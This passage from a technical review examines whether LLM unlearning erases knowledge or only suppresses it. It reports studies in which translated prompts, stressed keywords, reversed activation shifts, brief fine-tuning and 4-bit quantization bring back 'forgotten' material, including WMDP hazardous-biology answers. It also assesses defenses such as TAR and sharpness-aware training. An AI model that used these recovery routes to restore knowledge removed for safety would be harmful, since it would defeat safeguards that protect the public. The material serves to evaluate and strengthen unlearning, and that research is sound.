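Researchers can study retrieval routes by asking a model the same question in different languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about all of TOFU's fictional authors in one language, made it unlearn 1% of them in the same or another language, and then questioned it in all five. They mainly used DPO to train refusals, but GA and NPO gave similar patterns. A separate model scored whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

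The table shows the model's scores on questions about the forgotten authors, asked in the language in which it had learned about them. Each score is an average over five choices of authors.

| Learned in | Before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
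| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Unlearning in the original language almost eliminated correct answers, while unlearning in another language usually left most of them. Unlearning in English had by far the strongest effect on other languages, reducing the German score by 41 points and the Turkish score by 55. Forgetting tended to transfer better between languages with the same script or from the same family. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it transfers best from languages common in the pretraining data, such as English and Chinese. The table supports this for English, but unlearning in Chinese had less effect than unlearning in German on the other three languages.

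The Turkish result is surprising because the model that had learned the authors in Turkish scored only 11 when questioned in English, yet unlearning the English answers removed more than half of its Turkish score. One explanation is that the English questions reach the stored facts, but the model has trouble expressing them in English. When Xiang and colleagues asked this model questions in English and told it to answer in Turkish, its score rose by 33 points. Across language pairs, forgetting transferred more strongly when this gain was larger (a correlation of 0.5). So languages seem to be partly separate routes to shared knowledge, and a forget set can reach a fact through a language in which the model rarely produces it.

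To see where unlearning had acted, the researchers compared the hidden vectors for the same question in different languages, and in the same language before and after unlearning. The vectors hardly changed in the early and middle layers and diverged in the late ones. By itself, this is weak evidence that the facts survived, because even unrelated questions had very similar vectors. Another analysis suggests that the models diverged earlier. When the researchers projected the vectors onto the two directions of greatest variation, the models before and after unlearning were already clearly separated by layer 10 for Chinese questions.

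Their last experiment gives stronger evidence. They made a second model unlearn different authors and measured how its activations on English questions shifted. They then reversed that shift inside the original unlearned model, without any training. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma2-9B, and it helped in the other languages too. Random shifts of the same size had much less effect. Because the shift came from unlearning other authors, it could not have supplied the missing facts. But the recovery rates are probably close to the maximum, because the researchers tuned the strength of the reversal on the forgotten questions.

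The study therefore found both kinds of surviving knowledge. The forget set had largely not reached the facts that the model could still give in Turkish after unlearning in Chinese. Unlearning had targeted and hidden the facts that returned when the shift was reversed.

### Drawing attention back to keywords

A prompt can also offer a new route by stressing different parts of the same question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* measured how much each token of a prompt contributes to an answer $y$ by removing it:

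$$C(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x, y) - \text{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

Here LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the keywords. The researchers checked whether the keywords stayed largely the same after unlearning, for three language models and six unlearning methods, including GA and NPO with retain losses. They then gave each unlearned model the original keywords and counted how many lost answers came back. For comparison, they sampled several answers to the unchanged prompt.

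| Average over the six methods | News | Harry Potter | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same keywords, answer still correct | 69.6% | 49.6% | 24.3% |
| Same keywords, answer lost | 35.4% | 28.2% | 18.0% |
| Lost answers recovered by sampling | 33.8% | 15.3% | 31.3% |
| Lost answers recovered by stressing keywords | 51.2% | 30.7% | 54.4% |

The paper concludes that unlearning works mainly by disrupting the model's focus on keywords and often leaves the knowledge in place. The change in keywords does not establish this, because the contributions after unlearning are to the model's new answer, which may well depend on different words.

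The recovered answers are better evidence, since the reminders contained only words from the question. But the researchers tried several combinations of keywords for each question. Three independent guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 58% of the time, so much of the WMDP result could be due to luck. Lucky guesses are less likely for details in news articles, such as the size of a pay rise. It is also unclear whether a reminder triggers a way of recalling the fact that the forget set missed or weakens the suppression of the original way.

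Methods differ in how well they withstand changes to the prompt. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods by rewording and translating WMDP questions and by adding irrelevant text. One kind of added text raised ELM's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Accuracy changed little for RMU and two other methods, which kept most of their models' general ability. GradDiff also resisted the prompt changes, perhaps partly because its model had lost general ability.

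Such tests can miss knowledge that a model still holds. After RMU, neither rewording nor linear probes recovered the knowledge, but in earlier experiments further training brought much of it back. A method can evidently block many ways of recalling a fact without erasing it.

*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) applied four unlearning methods, including GA with a retain loss, to make code models stop using outdated features of programming libraries. All four reduced the outdated code in direct answers. But after every method, linear probes could still distinguish outdated from current usage as well as they could in the original model, and a little further training brought the old code back. The probe result alone could partly reflect general knowledge of programming, but the return of the old code is harder to explain that way.

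### Would broader forget sets help?

One possible remedy is to include more routes in the forget set. Wu and colleagues compared forget sets with one and three wordings per fact. For GA, the extra wordings changed the selectivity score by between −0.02 and +0.04. They raised it by up to 0.10 for task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget set and then subtracts the change in weights. These scores measure only outputs, so even the larger gains could come from wider suppression.

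Ye and colleagues propose targeting the concept that all the questions share. Their method, ROCR, edits one MLP matrix so that the name "Stephen King", for example, produces the internal representation of Donald Trump. On Llama 3, it reduced the probability of the right answer by 71% for direct questions and 25% for multiple choice, more than any of the other four methods. It also did less damage to retained answers in nearly every format. But ROCR is designed to redirect the model away from its knowledge of King, not to remove that knowledge. A question that describes King without naming him might not trigger the redirection.

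Inference is the hardest route for a forget set to cover. After unlearning who Reid Perry's father is, a model can still infer the answer if it retains the fact that Richard Perry has a son called Reid. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the remaining facts logically imply the forgotten one. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six patterns of reasoning that could recover a fact, and *GONE* (2026) tests chains of two or three steps. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target fact to choose which supporting facts to remove with it.

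Removing supporting facts takes away knowledge that the model may have been meant to keep. An oracle model trained without the sentence about Reid's father, but with the one about Richard's son, could make the same deduction. An unlearned model that makes it has not failed by the usual standard of matching an oracle, but it has failed by Deeb and Roger's standard, because its weights still determine the answer. A broader forget set can prevent the deduction only by making the model forget more than the original request covered. If unlearning merely suppresses the added facts, further training may restore them along with the target.

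## How stopping rules and utility limits keep the edit small

Even a forget set that covered every retrieval route could leave a fact in place if training barely changed the weights. Researchers commonly train at low learning rates for few steps, stop once the forget score is low enough, and reject runs that reduce general ability too much, all of which keep the change small. These practices are reasonable because larger changes often ruin the model.

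### Learning rates, stopping points and utility budgets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared learning rates across benchmarks in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The peak learning rate for unlearning is between 0.0000005 and 0.00001 on TOFU, and 0.00001 on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. Llama 3 8B was trained at up to 0.0003, 30 times the highest of these rates.

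That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because fine-tuning usually needs a lower learning rate than pretraining. In their NPO experiments, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 both to teach a model about TOFU's fictional authors and to unlearn them. But unlearning took fewer steps. Teaching 4,000 question-answer pairs in batches of 32 for five epochs takes 625 steps, while unlearning 10% of them for ten epochs takes about 125, and unlearning 1% takes little more than a dozen.

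The resulting edits are tiny. Researchers usually measure them by the L2 distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured a distance of 0.875 between the weights of Llama 3.2 1B before and after GA on TOFU. Spread over about 1.2 billion weights, that is a typical change of 0.000025 per weight.

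Stopping early is partly a way to avoid collapse. When GA was used to unlearn 1% of TOFU, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found no pattern that a user could use to decide when to stop. They compared methods at the epoch where each reached its best forget quality.

Other studies consider general ability when choosing settings or stopping points. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, selects settings and epochs by the average retain score minus the average forget score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) looks for settings that keep MMLU high and accuracy on the forget set low. On MUSE, *SEPS* (2025) follows earlier work and stops a run if its score on retained knowledge drops below a retrained model's score within ten epochs.

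These rules can reject a run that erases more. Suppose one run scores 70 on retained questions and 25 on forgotten ones, a difference of 45, and a longer run scores 64 and 24, a difference of 40. The rule selects the first run because its difference is larger, even if only the second removed the facts from the weights. Stopping as soon as the forget score is low also ends training before the slow loss of representations that Luo and colleagues saw in long runs.

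A limit on lost ability can cap the size of the edit directly. Suppose that moving the weights a distance $d$ reduces retained performance by at least $md^2/2$, for some constant $m$. A budget of $B$ then allows a distance of at most

$$d = \sqrt{2B/m}$$

so moving twice as far takes four times the budget. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* relies on a quadratic penalty of this kind and concedes that it is a strong assumption. It cannot hold in every direction, since many settings of the weights give the same outputs.

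In practice, the trade-off between forgetting and utility is still hard to avoid. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate or the weight of the forget loss lowers forget accuracy but often breaks the model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) penalised large updates and found that a stronger penalty protected retained knowledge but weakened forgetting. The range of usable learning rates can also be narrow. In one refusal-training run in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, three of the four learning rates left forget accuracy almost unchanged after eight epochs.

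### How NPO's gradient fades

NPO has a limit of its own, built into the loss. Differentiating $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The GA gradient is the same but without the fraction. The fraction equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely.

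With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, this requires a large fall in the answer's log-probability. A fall of 46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) makes $r^\beta = e^{-4.6} \approx 0.01$, so the factor is about $0.02/1.01 \approx 0.02$. The last column of the table shows what each fall means for a 40-token answer if the fall is spread equally across the tokens.

| Fall in log-probability | Factor on the gradient | Each token's probability, relative to the start |
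|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 1 |
| 8 nats | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 23 nats | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 46 nats | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 92 nats | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

For a long answer, NPO's gradient is almost zero while each token still has about a third of its original probability. For a one-token answer such as "1948", the same fall in the whole answer's probability would leave that token at around $10^{-20}$, so the limit hardly matters.

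The fading factor prevents the collapse that GA causes. Once $r^\beta$ is small, the factor is close to $2r^\beta$ and shrinks tenfold with each further fall of 23 nats. In plain gradient descent, each such fall therefore takes about ten times as many steps as the one before, whereas under GA each takes about the same number. But the fading also ends the pressure to change anything that still supports the answer. If the first few dozen nats came from suppression, further NPO training does little to remove the fact.

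Smaller gradients do not always produce a smaller edit. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales updates in a way that partly compensates for shrinking gradients. In Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' measurements, NPO moved Llama 3.2 1B slightly less than GA (0.748 against 0.875) but moved the 3B model slightly more (1.506 against 1.363).

### Classifiers that recover without seeing the forgotten images

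In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether small edits leave knowledge recoverable. They used image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain, so they could compare every unlearned network with one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten.

In their main experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then unlearned 500 of its 5,000 aeroplane pictures. They chose the least typical ones, because a network can usually recognise an ordinary aeroplane picture it was never trained on. A network retrained without these pictures classified just under half of them correctly. Many unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level.

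They then fine-tuned the networks on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on those pictures returned to nearly 100% in networks unlearned with several methods, including Circuit Breakers, random relabelling, and SCRUB, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones. The retrained network stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. The recovered accuracy therefore could not have come from the retain set alone, and the unlearned networks must have kept information about the forgotten pictures.

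Recovery was weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with test images the networks had never seen. The contrast with retrained networks also appeared when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. TAR, a method designed to make unlearning resist further training, added no resistance in these tests.

Two properties of the weights predicted which networks would recover. The first was L2 distance, with networks closer to the original generally recovering more. The second was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks on a straight line between two sets of weights:

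$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

If accuracy stays high all the way from $a=0$ to $a=1$, the two networks are linearly connected. A drop in between is called a barrier. Barriers separated the original network from the retrained network and from the more resistant unlearned networks. No barrier separated the original from SCRUB's unlearned network, so the two seem to lie in the same region of good solutions.

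Siddiqui and colleagues then proposed three methods that push the weights away from the original:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone covers a distance of about 66.
- Weight Dist Reg rewards L2 distance from the original weights while training on the retain set.
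- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss halfway between the original and the current weights, which creates a barrier.

On CIFAR-10, the first two methods resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. CBFT resisted less, although it produced the largest barrier, and it stayed fairly close to the original weights. This suggests that distance from the original weights predicts resistance better than barrier size does. On CIFAR-100, though, CBFT did resist relearning.

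The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. When the researchers reused their settings on the larger ResNet-34, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable again, probably because the settings no longer suited the network. Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg both disturb the network and rebuild it from retained data, without using a forget loss, which makes them closer to partial retraining than to GA or NPO.

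### Larger edits in language models

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues examined what happens when unlearning changes a language model more. They call forgetting catastrophic if abilities the model was meant to keep also collapse, and reversible if brief further training almost restores the original performance on the forget set. They varied the learning rate and the number of successive unlearning requests, each with its own forget set of arXiv abstracts and code.

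The results below are for Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. Before unlearning, it scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Relearning used all the forget sets together.

| Method, learning rate and requests | Forget set after unlearning | Retain set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, 0.000003, 100 requests | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
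| GA, 0.000005, 100 requests | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| GA, 0.00003, 6 requests | 36.3% | 36.1% | 70.5% | 58.7% |
| GA, 0.00003, 100 requests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| NPO, 0.000005, 100 requests | 51.0% | 52.3% | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| NPO, 0.00003, 100 requests | 37.8% | 37.9% | 57.0% | 45.6% |

A hundred GA requests at the two lower learning rates nearly eliminated the model's abilities, but relearning fully restored them. At the highest rate, the model could recover most of its performance after six requests, but a hundred requests permanently destroyed that performance. NPO at the highest rate did less damage, but the model still recovered only partly.

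The researchers could see the difference before relearning. For each layer, they measured how far the average activation had moved in the plane of the two directions along which the original activations varied most. Averaged over layers, the shift on forget-set text after a hundred GA requests was about 10 at the lowest rate, 12 at the middle rate and 133 at the highest. Relearning reduced the first two to about 2 and 1, but the third only to 105.

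These tests cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning, because they used the forget set itself as relearning data and had no oracle model for comparison. The recovery of the retain score is better evidence that the collapse was superficial. The clearest irreversible case is of little use because the model lost everything.

Xu, Yue and colleagues found a more promising case. They combined GradDiff with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights, and ran 50 requests at a learning rate of 0.00002. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and retain accuracy from 65.5% to 55.9%. Relearning on half of the retain set raised these accuracies only to 46.9% and 58.3%. But this relearning included no forget-set examples, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The researchers call the forgetting only "seemingly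 irreversible".

### Why rounding the weights can bring knowledge back

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, can undo unlearning without any training. To store a block of weights in $N$ bits, a simple scheme rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, the step is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.0312 rounds to 0.03 at 4 bits. If unlearning raises it by 0.000025, the typical change in the 1B model, it still rounds to 0.03, so the edit to that weight disappears.

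Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The table shows verbatim recall of the books and knowledge of retained material. The KL retain loss keeps the output distribution close to the original model's.

| | Recall, full precision | Recall, 8 bits | Recall, 4 bits | Retained, full precision | Retained, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
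| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA with KL retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Rounding to 4 bits did not help the retrained model recall the books, but it made both models unlearned with a retain loss behave much like the rounded original. Their scores on the knowledge they were meant to keep also rose, almost exactly to the rounded original's, which suggests that rounding undid the whole edit, including its side effects. The model unlearned with GA and no retain loss stayed at zero because GA had destroyed it. On average across the methods with a retain loss, the unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

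Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain this by the fact that the original and unlearned weights mostly round to the same values. Their explanation is correct but incomplete, because a weight already close to the boundary between two values needs only a tiny change to cross it. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, an edit of 0.000025 pushes about one in 400 across at 4 bits, and each of those moves by the full 0.01 between values. The average change is therefore still 0.000025, but it is now concentrated in a few weights, which makes its effect much less precise. Whether the forgetting survives must also depend on how sensitive it is to such disturbances.

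Wang, Deng and colleagues examined this sensitivity in a loss-landscape analysis published in September 2026. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $d$ raises the loss by about $hd^2/2$, where $h$ is the curvature. With $d = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100. They plotted the forget and retain losses along two random directions for a model that had unlearned news articles, and found that the forget loss was much more sharply curved. Rounding the weights can therefore push the model out of the narrow region where it has forgotten the articles, while barely affecting its other abilities.

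Curvature explains why forgetting is fragile, but it does not by itself explain why the old text returns instead of nonsense. The old text can return only if the weights still store it.

Both groups tried to make unlearning survive rounding. SURE, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, raises the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 but updates only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. When applied to GA with the KL retain loss, SURE cut verbatim recall of the books at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4. Scores on questions about the books fell much less, from 34.6 to 28.4, and retained knowledge fell from 51.3 to 35.5.

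Wang, Deng and colleagues instead simulate rounding during training. They apply it to rows of weights containing the roughly 0.1% of parameters whose forget loss is most curved relative to the retain loss, and they update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. These are the results at 4 bits on news articles:

| | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|
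| Retrained | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| GA with KL retain loss | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same with SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same with simulated rounding | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| NPO with KL retain loss | 53.7 | 48.8 |
| The same with SURE | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| The same with simulated rounding | 29.3 | 31.6 |

Both remedies reduced knowledge of the forgotten articles to the retrained model's level or below, but they also reduced knowledge the model was meant to keep. Simulated rounding did less of this damage, especially with GA. Neither group trained these models further to see whether the forgotten knowledge would return, so the remedies may only have suppressed it in a way that survives rounding.

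An edit small enough to preserve the model's usefulness often leaves the targeted knowledge easy to recover, and a larger edit usually damages other abilities.

### Does distance itself make forgetting last?

If distance from the original weights caused resistance to relearning, large edits that do little harm would make unlearning more robust. The best evidence for a causal role comes from experiments that changed the distance deliberately. Siddiqui and colleagues did this with their methods, and Lee and colleagues did it by mixing an unlearned model's weights with random ones, then training the result to match the unlearned model's outputs. The more randomness they added, the better the model resisted relearning. A 20% random share helped when the target was Korean, while arithmetic needed about 55%.

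But these experiments changed more than the distance. Random noise destroys stored information, and more noise requires more training to repair. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the training grew in proportion to the noise. Either the lost information or the extra training could explain the resistance.

Moving the weights a long way cannot by itself guarantee erasure. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, may take the network far from its original weights, yet it still computes exactly the same function. There can even be a loss barrier on the straight line between the two versions, because the network at the midpoint has two copies of an average neuron instead of the two different neurons it needs.

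Erasure doesn't always require a large change in the weights, either. On TOFU, the original model and the oracle both come from briefly fine-tuning the same pretrained model at a low learning rate. Their weights are probably close together, even though only the original contains knowledge of the forgotten authors.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested how well distance predicts relearning in language models. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU, averaged over three forget-set sizes. The last column shows how much extraction strength on the forget set rose after one epoch of training on the forget and retain sets together. Selective Pruning and the researchers' own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), set chosen weights to zero.

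| | Distance | Usefulness after unlearning | Rise in extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | – | 0.658 | 0.019 |
| GA | 1.363 | 0.384 | 0.376 |
| GradDiff | 0.937 | 0.584 | 0.358 |
| NPO | 1.506 | 0.663 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 1.488 | 0.664 | 0.700 |
| Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.589 | 0.257 |
| FRP | 162.3 | 0.555 | 0.102 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but relearning restored the answers much more strongly after RMU. Selective Pruning moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO but resisted relearning less. Across 30 models of both sizes, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with less recovery. Without the FRP models, the correlation was only −0.10.

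Their alternative measure scores an update by which weights it changes. It counts a weight as critical for forgetting if the weight is large and its input is more active on forgotten text than on retained text. The score is high when the update falls mainly on these weights and avoids those that matter more for retained text. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without FRP. However, the measure mostly separates pruning from gradient-based training. GA, GradDiff, NPO and RMU all scored below 0.01, so it does little to explain why NPO resisted relearning better than RMU.

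The distance that weights move seems more likely to be a side effect of erasing a fact than the cause. Changing the weights that hold the fact will often move them some distance, but moving other weights does not help. This may also be why Deeb and Roger could still recover facts after weakening the retain loss, which limits damage to the model. Weakening it allows a larger edit but does not direct that edit at the stored facts. Better targeting has not prevented damage to general ability either. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, FRP lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on retained data did not restore that accuracy, but the model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

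## Forget losses designed to resist relearning

Bootstrapping, SSIUU and weight-distance regularization each target one suspected cause of suppression, but other methods aim to make forgetting last. Some simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Others use a gentler loss so that training can run longer without ruining the model.

### Simulating the attacker

Ordinary forget losses measure a model only as it is, so training has no reason to prefer weights from which the knowledge cannot return. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, addressed this with TAR, which measures the model after an attack:

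$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a short fine-tuning run that tries to restore the knowledge. TAR starts from a model that has already unlearned the material by a simpler method. It then repeats these steps 750 times:

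1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at the copy's weights.
3. Apply that gradient to the original model, together with the gradient of the retain loss.

Applying the copy's gradient to the original model is an approximation, which avoids the cost of differentiating through the whole attack.

The results depended heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. When it rewarded a high prediction loss after the attack, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for a few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. When it rewarded high entropy, meaning evenly spread predictions, the model eventually blocked the attacker throughout its run.

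Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B against 28 fine-tuning attacks. Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and some ran for 5,000. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%, and on MMLU, excluding related subjects.

| | Biology before attacks | Biology after attacks, average | General knowledge before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
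| RMU | 31.2% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 24.0% | 31.3% | 54.9% |

TAR resisted most attacks but lowered general-knowledge scores by about 12 points. It failed against the two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Siddiqui and colleagues later found that TAR added no resistance in their image classifiers.

One attack suggests how TAR works. The attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps and stopped falling after about 200. At a loss of 7, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. A language model that had never read any biology would do far better, because much of a biology text is ordinary English, and its loss would keep falling with training. The plateau therefore suggests that TAR leaves weights that gradient descent can barely improve on this kind of text, whether or not the facts are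 still there.

### Missing knowledge and weights that are hard to train

A model can relearn slowly because it lacks the knowledge or because its weights are hard to train. In principle, it is easy to change how fast a model trains without changing what it knows. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs and the information it holds unchanged. But the gradients for the incoming weights become ten times smaller and those for the outgoing weights ten times larger, so gradient descent proceeds at a different speed. Deeper suppression can also slow relearning, as Luo and colleagues saw in their artificial language.

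These are the results to expect from several tests in the two clearest cases:

| Test | Knowledge missing, weights easy to train | Knowledge hidden, weights hard to train |
|---|---|---|
| Compare relearning speed with an oracle model | About the same | Can be as slow or slower |
| Teach new facts of a similar kind | Learns at normal speed | May learn slowly |
| Train on some forgotten facts and test those | Learns them | Learns them slowly, if at all |
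| Then test the other forgotten facts | Still wrong | Right once training gets through |
| Change the optimiser or fine-tuning method | Makes little difference | May bring the knowledge back |

A model can't forget data more thoroughly than an oracle that never saw it, so if the model relearns the data more slowly than the oracle, something other than forgetting must account for the difference.

Lee and colleagues ran the oracle comparison at ten learning rates, so poor relearning caused by one badly chosen rate is less likely to be mistaken for erasure. Deeb and Roger retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. TAR's tests varied the optimiser, learning rate and fine-tuning method. Parameter-efficient attacks succeeded, which suggests that some knowledge had survived, though the model may have learned part of what it regained from the attackers' data.

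### Looking for flat regions

NPO+SAM, from Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a single worst-case change to the weights. It targets the fragility that Wang, Deng and colleagues found in the sharply curved forget loss. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

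where $\delta$ is any change to the weights of length at most $\rho$. To a first approximation, the most harmful change points along the gradient of the forget loss. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, therefore moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in that direction, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the weights from their original position. For small $\rho$, this is roughly the same as minimising

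$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|_2$$

so training favours regions where the forget loss is flat.

One epoch of training on 20 to 60 forget-set examples brought harmful answers back in a model that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with plain NPO. Fan, Jia and colleagues report that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and helped against jailbreaks.

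But a flat forget loss does not require erasure. NPO's gradient fades as an answer becomes unlikely, so suppressing the answer more deeply can reduce the added penalty. Suppose a stored fact gives the right answer a lead of 5 and a bias of −30 hides it. The fact is intact, but small changes to either number leave the answer very unlikely. The objective also considers only weight changes of length up to $\rho$, and an attacker can exceed that by training for longer.

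### Making relearning slow on purpose

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, made slow relearning an explicit goal. Their metric adds up how far the loss on the forget set stays above its minimum while the model relearns:

$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^\infty \big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big]\,dt$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the model after relearning for time $t$, and $\theta^*$ is the model that fits the forget set best. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they proved that

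$$\text{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big]$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the loss's largest and smallest curvatures at the start of relearning. Their ratio, the condition number, measures how hard the loss is to minimise. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, a step size that suits the steep direction covers only 1% of the remaining distance in the flat direction, so covering 99% of it takes about 460 steps. If the curvatures are equal, one step is enough. Neither case depends on what the weights have stored.

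The unlearning method combines gradient ascent and retain training with shrinkage and noise:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

The term $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh set of random weights like those of an untrained network. With $\alpha = 0.999$, a thousand steps of shrinkage would reduce the original weights' contribution to 37%. This is aimed at knowledge that survives from the starting weights, and it may well destroy some of it.

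Tran and Woo give a different reason for the noise. They argue that untrained networks tend to have higher condition numbers and should therefore relearn more slowly. This is an argument for making the weights harder to train, and it is incomplete because raising the upper limit on relearning time does not guarantee slower relearning.

Their image classifiers relearned slowly under gradient descent while staying close to retrained networks in accuracy. But on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the changes made relearning slightly faster. Adding noise to an existing unlearning method called ESD reduced its nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but also reduced the relearning delay from 538 to 524. Adding noise and gradient ascent to SalUn halved the nudity score and reduced the delay from 530 to 507.

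The researchers used Adam for this test and attribute the reversal to Adam's behaviour. Adam rescales updates, which can partly offset a poor condition number. If they are right, the delay depends partly on how well the optimiser suits the weights, so a long delay under one optimiser is weak evidence of erasure.

### A bounded loss and longer training

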